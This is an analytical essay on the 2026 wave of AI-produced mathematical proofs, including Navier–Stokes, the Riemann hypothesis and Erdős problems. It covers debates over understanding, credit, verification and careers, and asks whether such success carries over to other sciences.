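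The company had described these as problems with no progress on the main result for at least a decade. The mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio told Scientific American that two recent papers by people had made such progress on non-sofic groups. The company's description doesn't affect the proof, but it makes the model's lead over human mathematicians look larger than it was.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a smooth solution to these equations can break down in finite time, at a point called a singularity. The problem is one of seven for which a foundation offered prizes of a million dollars each in 2000. OpenAI's system took about 88 hours and used 10,000 agents, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reported.

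However, OpenAI launched its agents after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. In Gowers's terms, such a rumour is a valuable hint, because it suggests that a famous problem is within reach. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, recounts that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on Navier–Stokes with AI tools for almost a year and had a breakthrough on 15 August. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the drafts that he and Alpöge had put into Codex, and wrote that he got no answer.

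The October results were further from Erdős's kind of mathematics. The local smoothing conjecture limits how long waves can stay sharply focused, and it implies the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room is needed to turn a needle. People had proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019 and Kakeya in three dimensions in 2025. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model proved both in every dimension, using a newly constructed auxiliary equation.

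The Exponential Time Hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of short conditions. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps. Better algorithms had reduced this to about 1.3^n, and the hypothesis was that the base could not be brought arbitrarily close to 1. The refutation is an algorithm that, for large enough n, takes fewer than b^n steps for any base b above 1. Hundreds of papers had assumed the hypothesis to show that other problems are hard, so researchers now have to check which of those results still hold. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* reports that an internal Claude model had found the core of its own refutation on 16 October with no human input.

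Two of the November results are also in computer science. One is a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits the advantage quantum computers can have over ordinary ones in answering yes-or-no questions about random data. Scott Aaronson, who co-proposed the conjecture, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. The other is an algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. It runs in time proportional to the network's size without making random choices, and the three people who published it wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI".

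### A counterexample anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one point into another using only addition and multiplication. The map from (x, y) to (x, y + x²) is an example, and subtracting x² from the second coordinate undoes it. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. If it isn't zero at a point, the map can be undone nearby. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller proposed that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the original map everywhere.

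Alpöge posted a counterexample on 19 July and credited Claude Fable 5 with finding it. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the counterexample, a map whose determinant is −2 at every point but which sends three different points to the same place. The map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one point back to three.

To check this, one differentiates the map's three formulas, multiplies out the determinant to confirm that everything except −2 cancels, then puts in the three points and compares the answers. A student with algebra software could do this in minutes, and someone had checked the result in Lean by the next morning. A single example was enough to disprove this conjecture, whereas disproving the unit distance conjecture required an infinite family of arrangements. Adding coordinates that the map leaves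 unchanged extends the example to every higher dimension, but it doesn't settle the two-dimensional case.

Explaining where the formulas came from is much harder. Terence Tao thought it "highly unlikely" that the model had found them by brute force, according to Alberto. Akhil Mathew, the University of Chicago mathematician who suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Roytburg that one can check the answer but "it would be nice to be able to tell a story".

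### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann proof is very different in length and human involvement. Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis is that all the zeros of the zeta function in the vertical strip between 0 and 1 lie on the strip's centre line, at 1/2. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The closer they are to the centre line, the more accurately a simple formula predicts the number of primes below a given number.

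OpenAI's release of 6 October included a 199-page proof that no zero lies beyond 7/8. By symmetry, none lies below 1/8 either, so the proof ruled out zeros in a quarter of the strip. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) explain in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had previously excluded zeros from a strip of any fixed width. They quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who was surprised that anyone could prove something so strong without also proving the full hypothesis.

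The difference between 7/8 and 1/2 is large in practice. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the October theorem limits the error in the predicted count to about 10²¹, or 5% of the total. The full hypothesis limits it to about 10¹², which is less than one part in a billion.

Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November, six weeks after the partial result. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, more than a thousand times as long as Theo's version of the unit distance proof. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take over six months. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its mathematical library, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

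To trust the 17-million-line proof, a person only has to check that its final statement is the Riemann hypothesis and that it assumes nothing extra. The computer checks the rest. The statement of OpenAI's October theorem, for example, takes nine lines. Michael Rubinstein, who ran his own checks, also confirmed a 76,000-line version from 25 November, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. That version is over 200 times shorter, so most of the original length was probably unnecessary.

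Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). This makes the proof extremely strong evidence of what a skilled mathematician can do with a model, but weaker evidence of what a model can do alone. The unit distance result was a much smaller theorem, but the model had less help with it. Citing the difficulty of the Riemann proof and the model's greater autonomy on the unit distance problem as if they belonged to one result overstates the evidence.

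### Why Erdős problems came first

In August, Quanta Magazine examined why so many of AI's early successes were Erdős problems. Its main explanation was that most of these problems are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which have been easier for language models than other areas. The problems also vary widely in difficulty, so a model with uneven abilities can solve some before it can solve most.

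The third reason was Thomas Bloom's website, which collects Erdős's problems. Erdős had scattered them over more than a thousand papers and stated some ambiguously, so Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each. Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, said that AI companies realised such a list "could effectively be a benchmark".

Early users still had to prompt the models carefully. Kevin Barreto told Quanta that GPT-5.2 made little progress when he told it a problem was unsolved, so he and Liam Price learned to present problems as easier than they were. Before May, most of the new solutions came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models, which surprised Bloom.

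The argument about fields doesn't explain the later results very well. The cycle double cover conjecture fits, since it is pure graph theory. But the Jacobian conjecture belongs to algebraic geometry, Navier–Stokes to differential equations, and local smoothing to harmonic analysis. Only two of OpenAI's ten August results resolved Erdős problems. The Riemann hypothesis is number theory, but it is very different from the elementary puzzles most people associate with Erdős.

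The argument about lists holds up better. OpenAI took Navier–Stokes from the Millennium Prize list, which also states each problem precisely. By October, the company had assembled about 4,000 problems from across mathematics. All of these problems have a definite answer that a proof can settle, and someone had already decided that the answer was worth knowing. The best explanation for the whole run is that models do well on questions with those properties, and Erdős problems were the largest convenient supply of them.

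### How the May forecasts turned out

In the companion paper, Bloom predicted "similar successes in many other areas of mathematics" in the coming months and years, and he was proved right within three months. Daniel Litt's guess that well-known problems with short, clever solutions were "not that rare" has also held up. The Jacobian conjecture is an especially good example, even though he had expected well-known problems in algebraic and arithmetic geometry to need new theory more often. OpenAI's October release also includes a 62-page paper on whether an algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions. The paper depends on two other new results in arithmetic geometry, which were still unconfirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote about them four days later.

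Timothy Gowers bet that AI would soon solve problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than expected, and he has clearly won. The successes are also no longer just counterexamples, which had worried him less than proofs. Models have since proved the cycle double cover conjecture, local smoothing and the Riemann hypothesis, and only 78 of the 372 October results (21%) are counterexamples.

OpenAI's researchers also obtained important results in theoretical computer science, with the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the new spanning tree algorithm. These results support Alexander Wei's hypothesis that progress in mathematics carries over to other problems. This was an easy test in one respect, because theoretical computer scientists also prove theorems. In 2025, OpenAI forecast significant discoveries in 2028 or later, but in mathematics they came more than a year before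 2028.

Doubts about AI's ability to produce long proofs soon looked mistaken. In July, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Roytburg that AI could not yet create a delicate 150-page proof. Less than three months later, OpenAI published its 199-page proof.

Gowers guessed that AI would soon be good at building theories and asking interesting questions, and it is not yet clear whether he was right. Buzzard said in the same interview that machines were "abysmal" at asking questions, and in August Noam Brown of OpenAI said that Astra was not creating new branches of mathematics or posing interesting conjectures. Nothing in the table contradicts Buzzard or Brown, because people posed all the named problems in it.

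### Counting the failures

The table is good evidence that the problems became harder and more varied, but we can't work out a rate of discovery from it. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Tao as saying in a July lecture that "successes are announced and failures are not". When OpenAI announced its ten results, Brown acknowledged that it had tried other major problems without success. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in a note on the announcement that the company hadn't given the number of failures.

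The dates can mislead too. Soon after Astra proved that non-sofic groups exist, two public models did the same in ordinary chat windows, according to a comment quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Those models may have benefited from someone knowing what to ask for. But if they could have found the proof earlier, the date in the table is only when somebody asked, and a run of results may partly reflect people giving models more open problems to try.

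Four projects at least reported how many problems they tried:

| Date in 2026 | Who ran the test | Problems tried | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | A team led by Google DeepMind | 700 Erdős conjectures | 4 | 0.6% |
| May | A second DeepMind team | 353 Erdős problems already in Lean | 9 | 2.5% |
| From August | Adamczewski and Bloom | 68 of the hardest open Erdős problems | 2 | 3% |
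| October | OpenAI | About 4,000 open problems | 372, of which about 234 fully | 9%, or 6% fully |

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) give the January figure in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. They also found forgotten solutions to nine more problems. The October total comes from TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

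The lists are too different for the rising percentages to show a trend. Adamczewski and Bloom note that DeepMind's nine solutions in May came from only seven distinct problems, four of them unambiguously resolved. Their own list deliberately leaves out easy problems. OpenAI's count includes partial solutions. Leech and colleagues classify 63% of its results as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. By 10 October, the company had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen.

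Cost estimates have the same gap. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average October result at about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the whole run cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or $1,700 to $17,000 for each full solution.

The best evidence of a trend comes from tracking one list of problems over time. Adamczewski and Bloom's list consists of 68 problems that were unsolved in August. Of the five models they tested, only GPT-6 Astra solved any. It first solved two, then reached five with larger budgets and repeated attempts, at a cost of over $220,000. One of the five was a question from 1931 that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. Another 172 completed attempts, on 56 of the remaining problems, all failed.

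By 29 October, however, the benchmark's website listed 17 of the 68 as solved, many of them in OpenAI's October release. That is a quarter of a list chosen for its difficulty, solved in about three months. Bloom estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this quality before then. The jump from five to 17 suggests that a better model helped more than spending more on Astra, though people may have solved some of the 17. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, warns that even this list is a narrow guide to mathematics.

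Scores on benchmarks with known answers rose much faster. The Decoder reported that on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026 and its Fable 5 scored 88% a few months later. OpenAI reports a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra. But Astra solved few of the 68 open problems, so a near-perfect score on questions that people have already answered is weak evidence of how many unanswered ones a model can solve.

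Bloom's website has a longer record. In 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, he changed the status of 111 problems from open to solved, about five or six a month. According to Howlett's *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (2026), AI then helped move about 100 more to solved between October and mid-February. That is roughly four times the earlier pace, but most of the gain came from finding solutions in old papers. By August 2026, the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones.

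Some of the new solutions also replace human work. Noga Alon, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying to solve them because "there is no point anymore".

Understanding the proofs takes longer than producing them. Bloom told Quanta that people now post 100- to 200-page AI-written papers that no human has read or is going to read. Lean can verify that such a proof is correct, but mathematicians still need to work out which ideas in it are new and where else they apply. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls OpenAI's October manuscripts "a form of raw research data". OpenAI has asked outside experts, including two of the people who proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, to organise groups to study them.

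## What did the "golden age" essays claim?

In the summer of 2026, several writers asked whether AI was bringing about a "golden age" of mathematics, often citing the unit distance result. They meant different things by the phrase. Some expected many more theorems, some expected people and machines to do research together, and a few hoped more people would be able to take part. A machine's proof is clearly relevant to how many theorems there will be, but it is much weaker evidence about who will do mathematics or how well anyone will understand it.

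### Where the phrase came from

Timothy Gowers predicted in 2000 that computers would become good enough at proving theorems to revolutionise pure mathematics within a century. He imagined that a golden age would come first, in which computers would do the boring parts of research and leave the deep ideas to people. He also warned that it was "unlikely to last for long", according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, an August 2026 survey of the debate. Most of the people who later borrowed the phrase left out his view that the golden age was a stage on the way to machines taking over.

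In April 2026, four researchers at Carnegie Mellon University revived the idea of a golden age, writing in *Doubly Saturated Ramsey Graphs* that "we are now entering this golden age" (Przybocki, Mackey and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI announced the unit distance disproof a month later, so the researchers' claim was not based on it.

New Scientist took up the phrase in June with the headline "A golden age of maths is dawning and mathematicians are freaking out". The logician Jeremy Avigad later cited the headline in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* (2026) as an example of how the media had stoked anxiety. The magazine also described mathematicians hoping for a place in "an increasingly machine-led future", a phrase that Harris quoted in *Knowledge Collapse*. In the future Gowers described, people would still lead.

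In July, Trefor Bazett, who teaches mathematics at the University of Victoria in Canada, wrote an essay for The Conversation. The technology site Stuff reprinted it on 25 July. He presented the golden age as something "some mathematicians suggest", not as his own forecast. His main example was the Carnegie Mellon paper.

### From nine examples to a theorem

The paper belongs to Ramsey theory, which studies how large a structure can get before some pattern has to appear in it. For example, any group of six people includes three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. Five people can avoid both if they sit in a circle and each knows only the two people in the adjacent seats.

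If any two strangers in that circle got to know each other, three people would all be acquainted, and if any two acquaintances had never met, three people would all be strangers. Przybocki and colleagues call an arrangement with this property "doubly saturated" and study the general case, in which no s people all know each other and no t people are all strangers.

In 1980 two mathematicians asked whether the circle of five was the only doubly saturated arrangement. Two others, Grinstead and Roberts, found three more and asked whether there were any beyond those. The question then lay dormant for over forty years. Przybocki and colleagues answered it in stages:

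1. They used a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to satisfy a long list of yes-or-no conditions, to search for examples with s = 4 and t = 5. It showed that there are none with 18 people or fewer, but at 19 it had not finished after a day.
2. They guessed that an example might look the same from every seat in a circle, as the circle of five does. With that restriction, the search found one with 19 people.
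3. ChatGPT-5.1 Pro wrote code that found similar examples for every t from 6 to 12.
4. They asked ChatGPT for a general pattern and steered it towards the approaches they found promising. It found a formula that fitted all nine known examples, but it could not prove that the formula always worked.
5. When ChatGPT-5.4 Pro came out, they tried again, and it produced both a proof and a simpler formula.
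6. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote out a detailed proof, and Aristotle, a system made by the company Harmonic, turned it into over 1,000 lines of Lean after two attempts.

The formula gives an example with s = 4 for every t from 4 upwards, so there are infinitely many. In each example, 6t − 11 people sit in a circle. With m = t − 2, each person knows the people m seats away and those 2m + 1 to 3m seats away, in either direction. When t = 4, there are 13 people, and each knows the people 2, 5 and 6 seats away. No four of them all know each other, and no four are all strangers.

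This is close to what Gowers had in mind. People chose the question, guessed the symmetry and judged which approaches were promising, while software did what the paper calls "essentially all of the tedious work". But the researchers' role shrank during the project. They had to guide ChatGPT to the formula, and the later model then proved it with almost no guidance.

It is weaker evidence that mathematics is speeding up. The researchers believe the theorems would have been very hard to find without computers, but they don't compare the time they spent with how long the work would otherwise have taken. Few people had been working on the question, so the fact that it stayed open for forty years doesn't show that it was hard.

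### What Bazett and others made of the disproof

Bazett called the unit distance problem the most significant Erdős problem that AI had solved, but he put more weight on what happened a week later, when people adapted the technique from its solution to disprove the sum-product conjecture. In his words, "humans were able to climb one step higher due to advances by AI". Bloom and colleagues confirm the link between the two results, but it is only one example, and they were experts in exactly the right areas.

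He also described AI's limits. People still produced most of the new results published in any month. AI did well in some fields, such as graph theory, but others seemed resistant. For every problem AI had solved, there were "huge numbers of problems" that it had tried and failed to solve. He thought the six remaining Millennium Prize problems looked as far out of reach for AI as for people. He understood why students feared that AI would replace them, but wrote that "we're not close to that yet".

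*A Golden Age of Mathematics may be at Hand* (ThatsMaths, 20 August 2026), a column that also appeared in The Irish Times, gives the phrase a more machine-centred meaning. It describes a new kind of experimental mathematics, in which people set computers to search vast numbers of possibilities for new and interesting results. As evidence, it cites the perfect scores that several AI models had just achieved at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, which only 1% of the students matched, and a language model's solution of the unit distance problem. The column treats the disproof mainly as a sign of further successes, predicting "many more victories soon".

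The disproof does not fit that meaning of a golden age well. OpenAI's model tried many approaches, but it was answering a question that Erdős had asked in 1946. Experimental mathematics also requires someone to notice an unexpected pattern and see that it is worth trying to prove. The Ramsey paper is a better example of experimental mathematics, although people chose that question too.

Another August essay, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026), cites the same disproof as evidence of both the power and the limits of AI, and describes models as "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". Both readings were reasonable in August, because one success shows that a model can sometimes match experts, but not that it can do the rest of their job.

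### Is the theorem the product?

The main reply to the golden age essays also predates the disproof. In April, the mathematician and writer David Bessis opened an essay with a remark by the Fields medalist William Thurston that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves" (Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*). The essay's subtitle was "How AI could destroy mathematics and barely touch it". Both sides later used the unit distance result to illustrate the basic case they had already made.

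Michael Harris, a number theorist, gave the most hostile account in *Knowledge Collapse*, which Boston Review published on 10 June. He argued that mathematics works as a gift economy, in which people share understanding freely, while AI companies want mathematical trophies to attract investment. He thought the unit distance result was arguably less interesting than a theorem in algebraic geometry that a Google DeepMind system had proved in March. In his view, the unit distance result became world news because Erdős's name works like a brand and OpenAI was promoting itself before a share listing.

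Harris is right about the incentives, but they don't explain why mathematicians were interested. Specialists considered the problem one of the best known in their field long before OpenAI existed. The proof also meets a standard that Harris himself quotes from the mathematician Yuri Manin, that a good proof "makes us wiser". Mathematicians learned from it that number theory could answer questions about points in the plane, and they used the idea again within days. Harris's complaint about secrecy is harder to answer, because OpenAI has still not explained how it trained the model.

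On 13 August, Benjamin Collas of Kyoto University made a more general version of the argument in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026). Collas calls theorems and proofs the "residue" of mathematical work, and human understanding its product. AI makes theorems and proofs easy to produce, but someone still has to read each result, connect it to other work and teach it. If that takes as long as before, faster proofs only widen "the distance between what exists and what is understood".

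His best evidence comes from Thurston's career. Early on, Thurston proved so many theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, that colleagues advised each other to stay out of the subject. Within a couple of years nearly everyone had left it, although plenty of interesting questions remained. Even without AI, a rapid series of correct theorems had left fewer people thinking about the subject.

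The unit distance result had the opposite effect, at least at first, drawing in number theorists such as Daniel Litt who had hardly thought about the problem before. But Noga Alon has since given up on solving Erdős problems, which is the response Collas would predict if AI keeps solving them first.

Collas also proposed four questions to ask when a company announces a theorem, and the disproof does fairly well on them:

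- **Is the complete argument public?** The proof is, but OpenAI released only a rewritten summary of the model's reasoning.
- **Who chose the problem and its wording, and when?** Erdős posed it, OpenAI put it in a test set of undisclosed size, and an AI system wrote the prompt.
- **Who checked the result independently?** Outside experts did, and there are Lean versions.
- **Is there a named person to whom other mathematicians can put questions?** OpenAI's paper has no named authors, but the companion paper has nine.

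The claim that AI leaves understanding untouched is open to doubt. Collas, a critic of the excitement over theorems, says that nobody can count understanding, which makes it hard to show that it isn't growing. He also accepts that a student can now test an intuition in an afternoon instead of over months. If that is common, AI is directly speeding up individual people's understanding. He hopes that such tools will make advanced mathematics easier to enter and more inclusive. This is the clearest case for a golden age of wider access.

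### Tao's pipeline and Avigad's wider view

Terence Tao wrote the essay on the goals of mathematics that came out of the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) confirms that he gave the lecture behind it in Philadelphia in July. Tao assumed, rather than argued, that AI would soon handle a reasonable share of research tasks, and asked what mathematicians should then want.

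In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) argues that solving as many open problems as possible is not enough. The solutions might be wrong, so someone has to verify them. A verified proof might still be unreadable, so someone has to explain it. Other mathematicians then have to absorb and accept the result, and eventually it should become part of the standard theory that students learn. These steps used to follow fairly reliably from solving hard problems, because people had to understand a problem to solve it, but AI can produce a solution that nobody understands.

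The field then advances only as fast as its slowest step. Suppose a field produces 100 proofs a year and could absorb 120. If AI raises production to 1,000, the field can absorb only 120 of them, 20 more than before, and the other 880 pile up every year. Tao calls this a move from proof scarcity to "proof abundance". He would treat a proof as incomplete if no human can properly explain it, even when a computer has verified it.

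AI could help with the later steps too. Tao expects it to get much better at exposition, though he warns that very smooth writing can hide which parts of an argument are hard. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT go further in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), suggesting that mathematicians use AI to interpret and combine AI-generated results and to repair the existing literature. That would raise the figure of 120 in the example above. Tao doubts that the figure would rise as fast as production, because a community needs time to agree on what matters.

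Avigad, writing on 24 August, was more optimistic and objected to a different assumption. He thought mathematicians, Tao included, were discussing AI as if its only use were to prove theorems for them. He also counted SAT solvers, proof checkers, and neural networks that find patterns in mathematical data as AI. He thought these tools could show people things they would never have thought to ask about. But he complained that the race to settle famous conjectures was "sucking the air out of the room".

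The Ramsey paper supports Avigad because a language model was only one of several tools used in it, but the unit distance result doesn't, since a language model produced it by reasoning alone. Avigad admitted that the other methods had been far less successful, and attributed this partly to the billions of dollars that companies had spent on language models. That may be true, but we can only guess how much the neglected methods would achieve with more money. His case is stronger for proof checking, which became essential once AI proofs grew too long for people to referee.

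### Checking, credit, access and careers

Science News raised more practical concerns less than three weeks after the announcement. In *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails*, Hulick (2026) reported that the result was correct but that it challenged three norms of mathematics: checking proofs, crediting ideas and keeping research open to everyone. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which Harris helped to write and more than 3,000 mathematicians have signed, addresses similar concerns.

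The disproof was easy to check, but checking other AI-generated proofs is a greater burden. Scientific American reported that journal editors receive more AI proofs than they can vet. Tao found dozens of AI-generated submissions on the Erdős problems site. Many had no expert willing to vouch for them, and some submitters said they weren't qualified to judge what they had submitted.

Lean is the best answer to this, though it can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Collas describes a project whose members found halfway through that Lean had accepted a different theorem from the one they meant to prove. Lean functions can return arbitrary "junk" values where they should be undefined, and this had changed the statement's meaning without invalidating any proof.

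Checking a proof doesn't settle who deserves credit for it. The disproof left out some closely related work, and a more serious dispute followed OpenAI's ten results in August. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that the sphere-packing proof depended on an argument he and a collaborator had published in 2016, and that OpenAI's paper presented this argument as its own. He said this pointed to research misconduct, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper. Until a company adds a missing citation, readers may think an idea is new and miss the earlier work that explains it.

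Mathematical research has traditionally needed little more than paper and a library. Anyone can read the unit distance proof, but nobody outside OpenAI could use the model that found it. OpenAI's later offer of free access to its models partly addresses this, but Collas points out that a company can withdraw such access at any time, and by then many researchers may depend on it.

Opinion changed too fast for people to plan a career around it. In *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026), Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney recalled that in early May he was still preparing slides to persuade mathematicians that language models could sometimes be useful. On 10 September Ken Ono, who had left academia for the start-up Axiom Math, told about 150 people at Berkeley, many of them students, that they might be entering a profession "that might not even exist". They reacted with anger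 and frustration, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026). *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026), a guide for students dated 9 September, notes that people who work for AI start-ups are heavily over-represented among those announcing the end of human mathematics.

There is little evidence yet about jobs. Harris reported that cuts to American graduate programmes had already eliminated 200 mathematics PhD places in 2026, so AI isn't necessarily the cause of a shortage of positions. Etingof and Gerovitch want departments to base hiring more on talks, discussion and mentoring, and less on published papers. That would reward understanding but wouldn't create new posts. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) says the advancement of mathematics and the survival of mathematicians "may diverge".

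### Faster proofs and faster understanding

The argument over how many theorems AI could prove, and how difficult they could be, was settled in autumn 2026. Bazett had judged the Millennium problems out of reach, but OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof less than seven weeks after the reprint. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The "many more victories" that ThatsMaths expected have arrived, and Schneier on Security's comparison with experienced mathematicians no longer holds for proving theorems.

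The hope that people and machines would work together is less certain to be fulfilled. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, Scott Aaronson wrote that he didn't expect ever again to prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it", Quanta Magazine reported. If Aaronson is right, Gowers's golden age may have lasted only months, much as Gowers feared. But Levent Alpöge guided Claude for much of the work on the Riemann hypothesis, so skilled people still contributed to at least one of the hardest results. In late October, Ben Green of Oxford told a meeting at the Royal Society that there was still "the potential for a golden age", but that much of what mathematicians value was under threat (Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?*).

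Harris had written in June that many mathematicians imagined an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a nightmare, a million lines long and beyond human understanding. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that the real one was 17 million lines long and that Alpöge announced it in only four pages. A much shorter version followed within days, so the length of a first proof is a poor guide to how hard the argument will be to understand. Even the shorter version is much too long to read like an ordinary paper.

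An older problem shows the gap more clearly. In 1947 Heinz Hopf asked which spheres have a "complex structure", a consistent way of labelling their points with complex numbers. By 1951 mathematicians had answered the question in every dimension except six. Alpöge announced in August that the six-dimensional sphere has one, and posted a paper of nearly 100 pages written with Claude. Stanford mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid called it "so poorly written that it will take a while to check". A version of the statement had a formal proof by September, but Abouzaid said the effort to digest Alpöge's argument had "just begun" (Kakaes, in *Transformation*).

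Because the unit distance proof was short and used familiar tools, mathematicians understood it much faster than the six-sphere result. Each counts as one solved problem, but within a week only the unit distance result had changed what other mathematicians could do, and people did most of the work of explaining it.

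## Does success in mathematics carry over to other sciences?

Outside mathematicians had confirmed the unit distance disproof by the day OpenAI announced it, and within days others were building on it. Few results in biology or medicine could be confirmed and built on that quickly, whoever found them, because someone has to do experiments first. OpenAI's argument that the disproof points to faster science therefore depends on whether the model reasons as well about other subjects, and on how much of the work in those subjects is reasoning.

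### What makes a field easy to check

Few scientific questions are as exact as a problem in mathematics. Erdős's conjecture can be stated in one line, and everyone agrees on what would refute it. To find out whether a drug slows lung scarring, researchers must decide which patients to include, how long to treat them, what to measure and how big a difference would matter. If they choose badly, a model's answer could be correct and still be no use to a doctor.

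Checking a proof is also quick, and the result is close to final. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are right. If they are proofs written in Lean, the computer accepts those 10 and rejects the others. If they are hypotheses in biology, good experiments might detect 80% of the true ones and wrongly support 5% of the false ones. That gives 8 real discoveries and about 50 false ones, and researchers would need further experiments to tell them apart. Running a model through a long list of open problems therefore works much better in mathematics than it would in biology.

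Easy checking probably also helps in training. A company can have a model attempt a problem thousands of times and reward the attempts that a computer marks as correct, but it can't do that with a drug trial. Models may therefore have improved fastest where checking is easiest. If so, they are less capable in other sciences than their record in mathematics suggests.

OpenAI's model also needed no new data. Biologists often have to grow cells to get their evidence, and some of what they know about growing them isn't in any paper. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang et al., 2026) lists this kind of tacit knowledge among the reasons it is harder for AI to contribute to research than to coding or writing.

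### The case for transfer

The best argument that success in mathematics carries over to other sciences is that a general-purpose model found the proof by connecting two fields whose specialists often knew little of each other's work. Scientists in every field specialise like this, so biology and chemistry probably also contain useful connections that nobody has noticed.

There is some evidence that AI helps people make such connections. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) analysed over a million publications from 2004 to 2024. Papers that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity, measured by a combination of novelty and citations. Papers that applied existing AI models as tools were especially good at combining old knowledge in new ways, but less good at introducing new concepts. That resembles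 the unit distance proof, which combined known ideas and built no new theory. However, the comparison doesn't show that AI made the papers more creative, since ambitious teams may have been quicker to adopt it. Most of the papers also predate reasoning models.

Other evidence suggests that success can fail to carry over even between similar tasks. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which business consultants used an AI model. On tasks within the model's abilities, they completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work of about 30% higher quality than consultants without it. On a task just outside its abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer. If success on one consulting task is a poor guide to success on another, the same holds for fields as far apart as number theory and cell biology.

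The Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) says that AI already appears to be speeding up research in general. Its examples are the Navier–Stokes proof, AI coding tools and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Only AlphaFold comes from an experimental science, and it is a specialised system, so it is weak evidence of what a general-purpose reasoning model can do there.

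### How much faster would a whole project go?

Even if the model's reasoning transfers perfectly, it will speed up only part of most projects. Let f be the share of a project's time that AI speeds up, and let s be how many times faster that part becomes. If the project used to take one unit of time, the unaffected part still takes 1 − f and the rest now takes f/s. The whole project therefore speeds up by a factor of

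1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a project that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole project can go. If AI makes 30% of a project 100 times faster, the project takes 0.7 + 0.003 = 0.703 of its old time, making it only about 1.4 times as fast. If AI does the same for 90% of the project, the project takes 0.109 of its old time, making it about 9.2 times as fast.

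| Share of the time sped up (f) | That part 10 times faster | That part 100 times faster | That part instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
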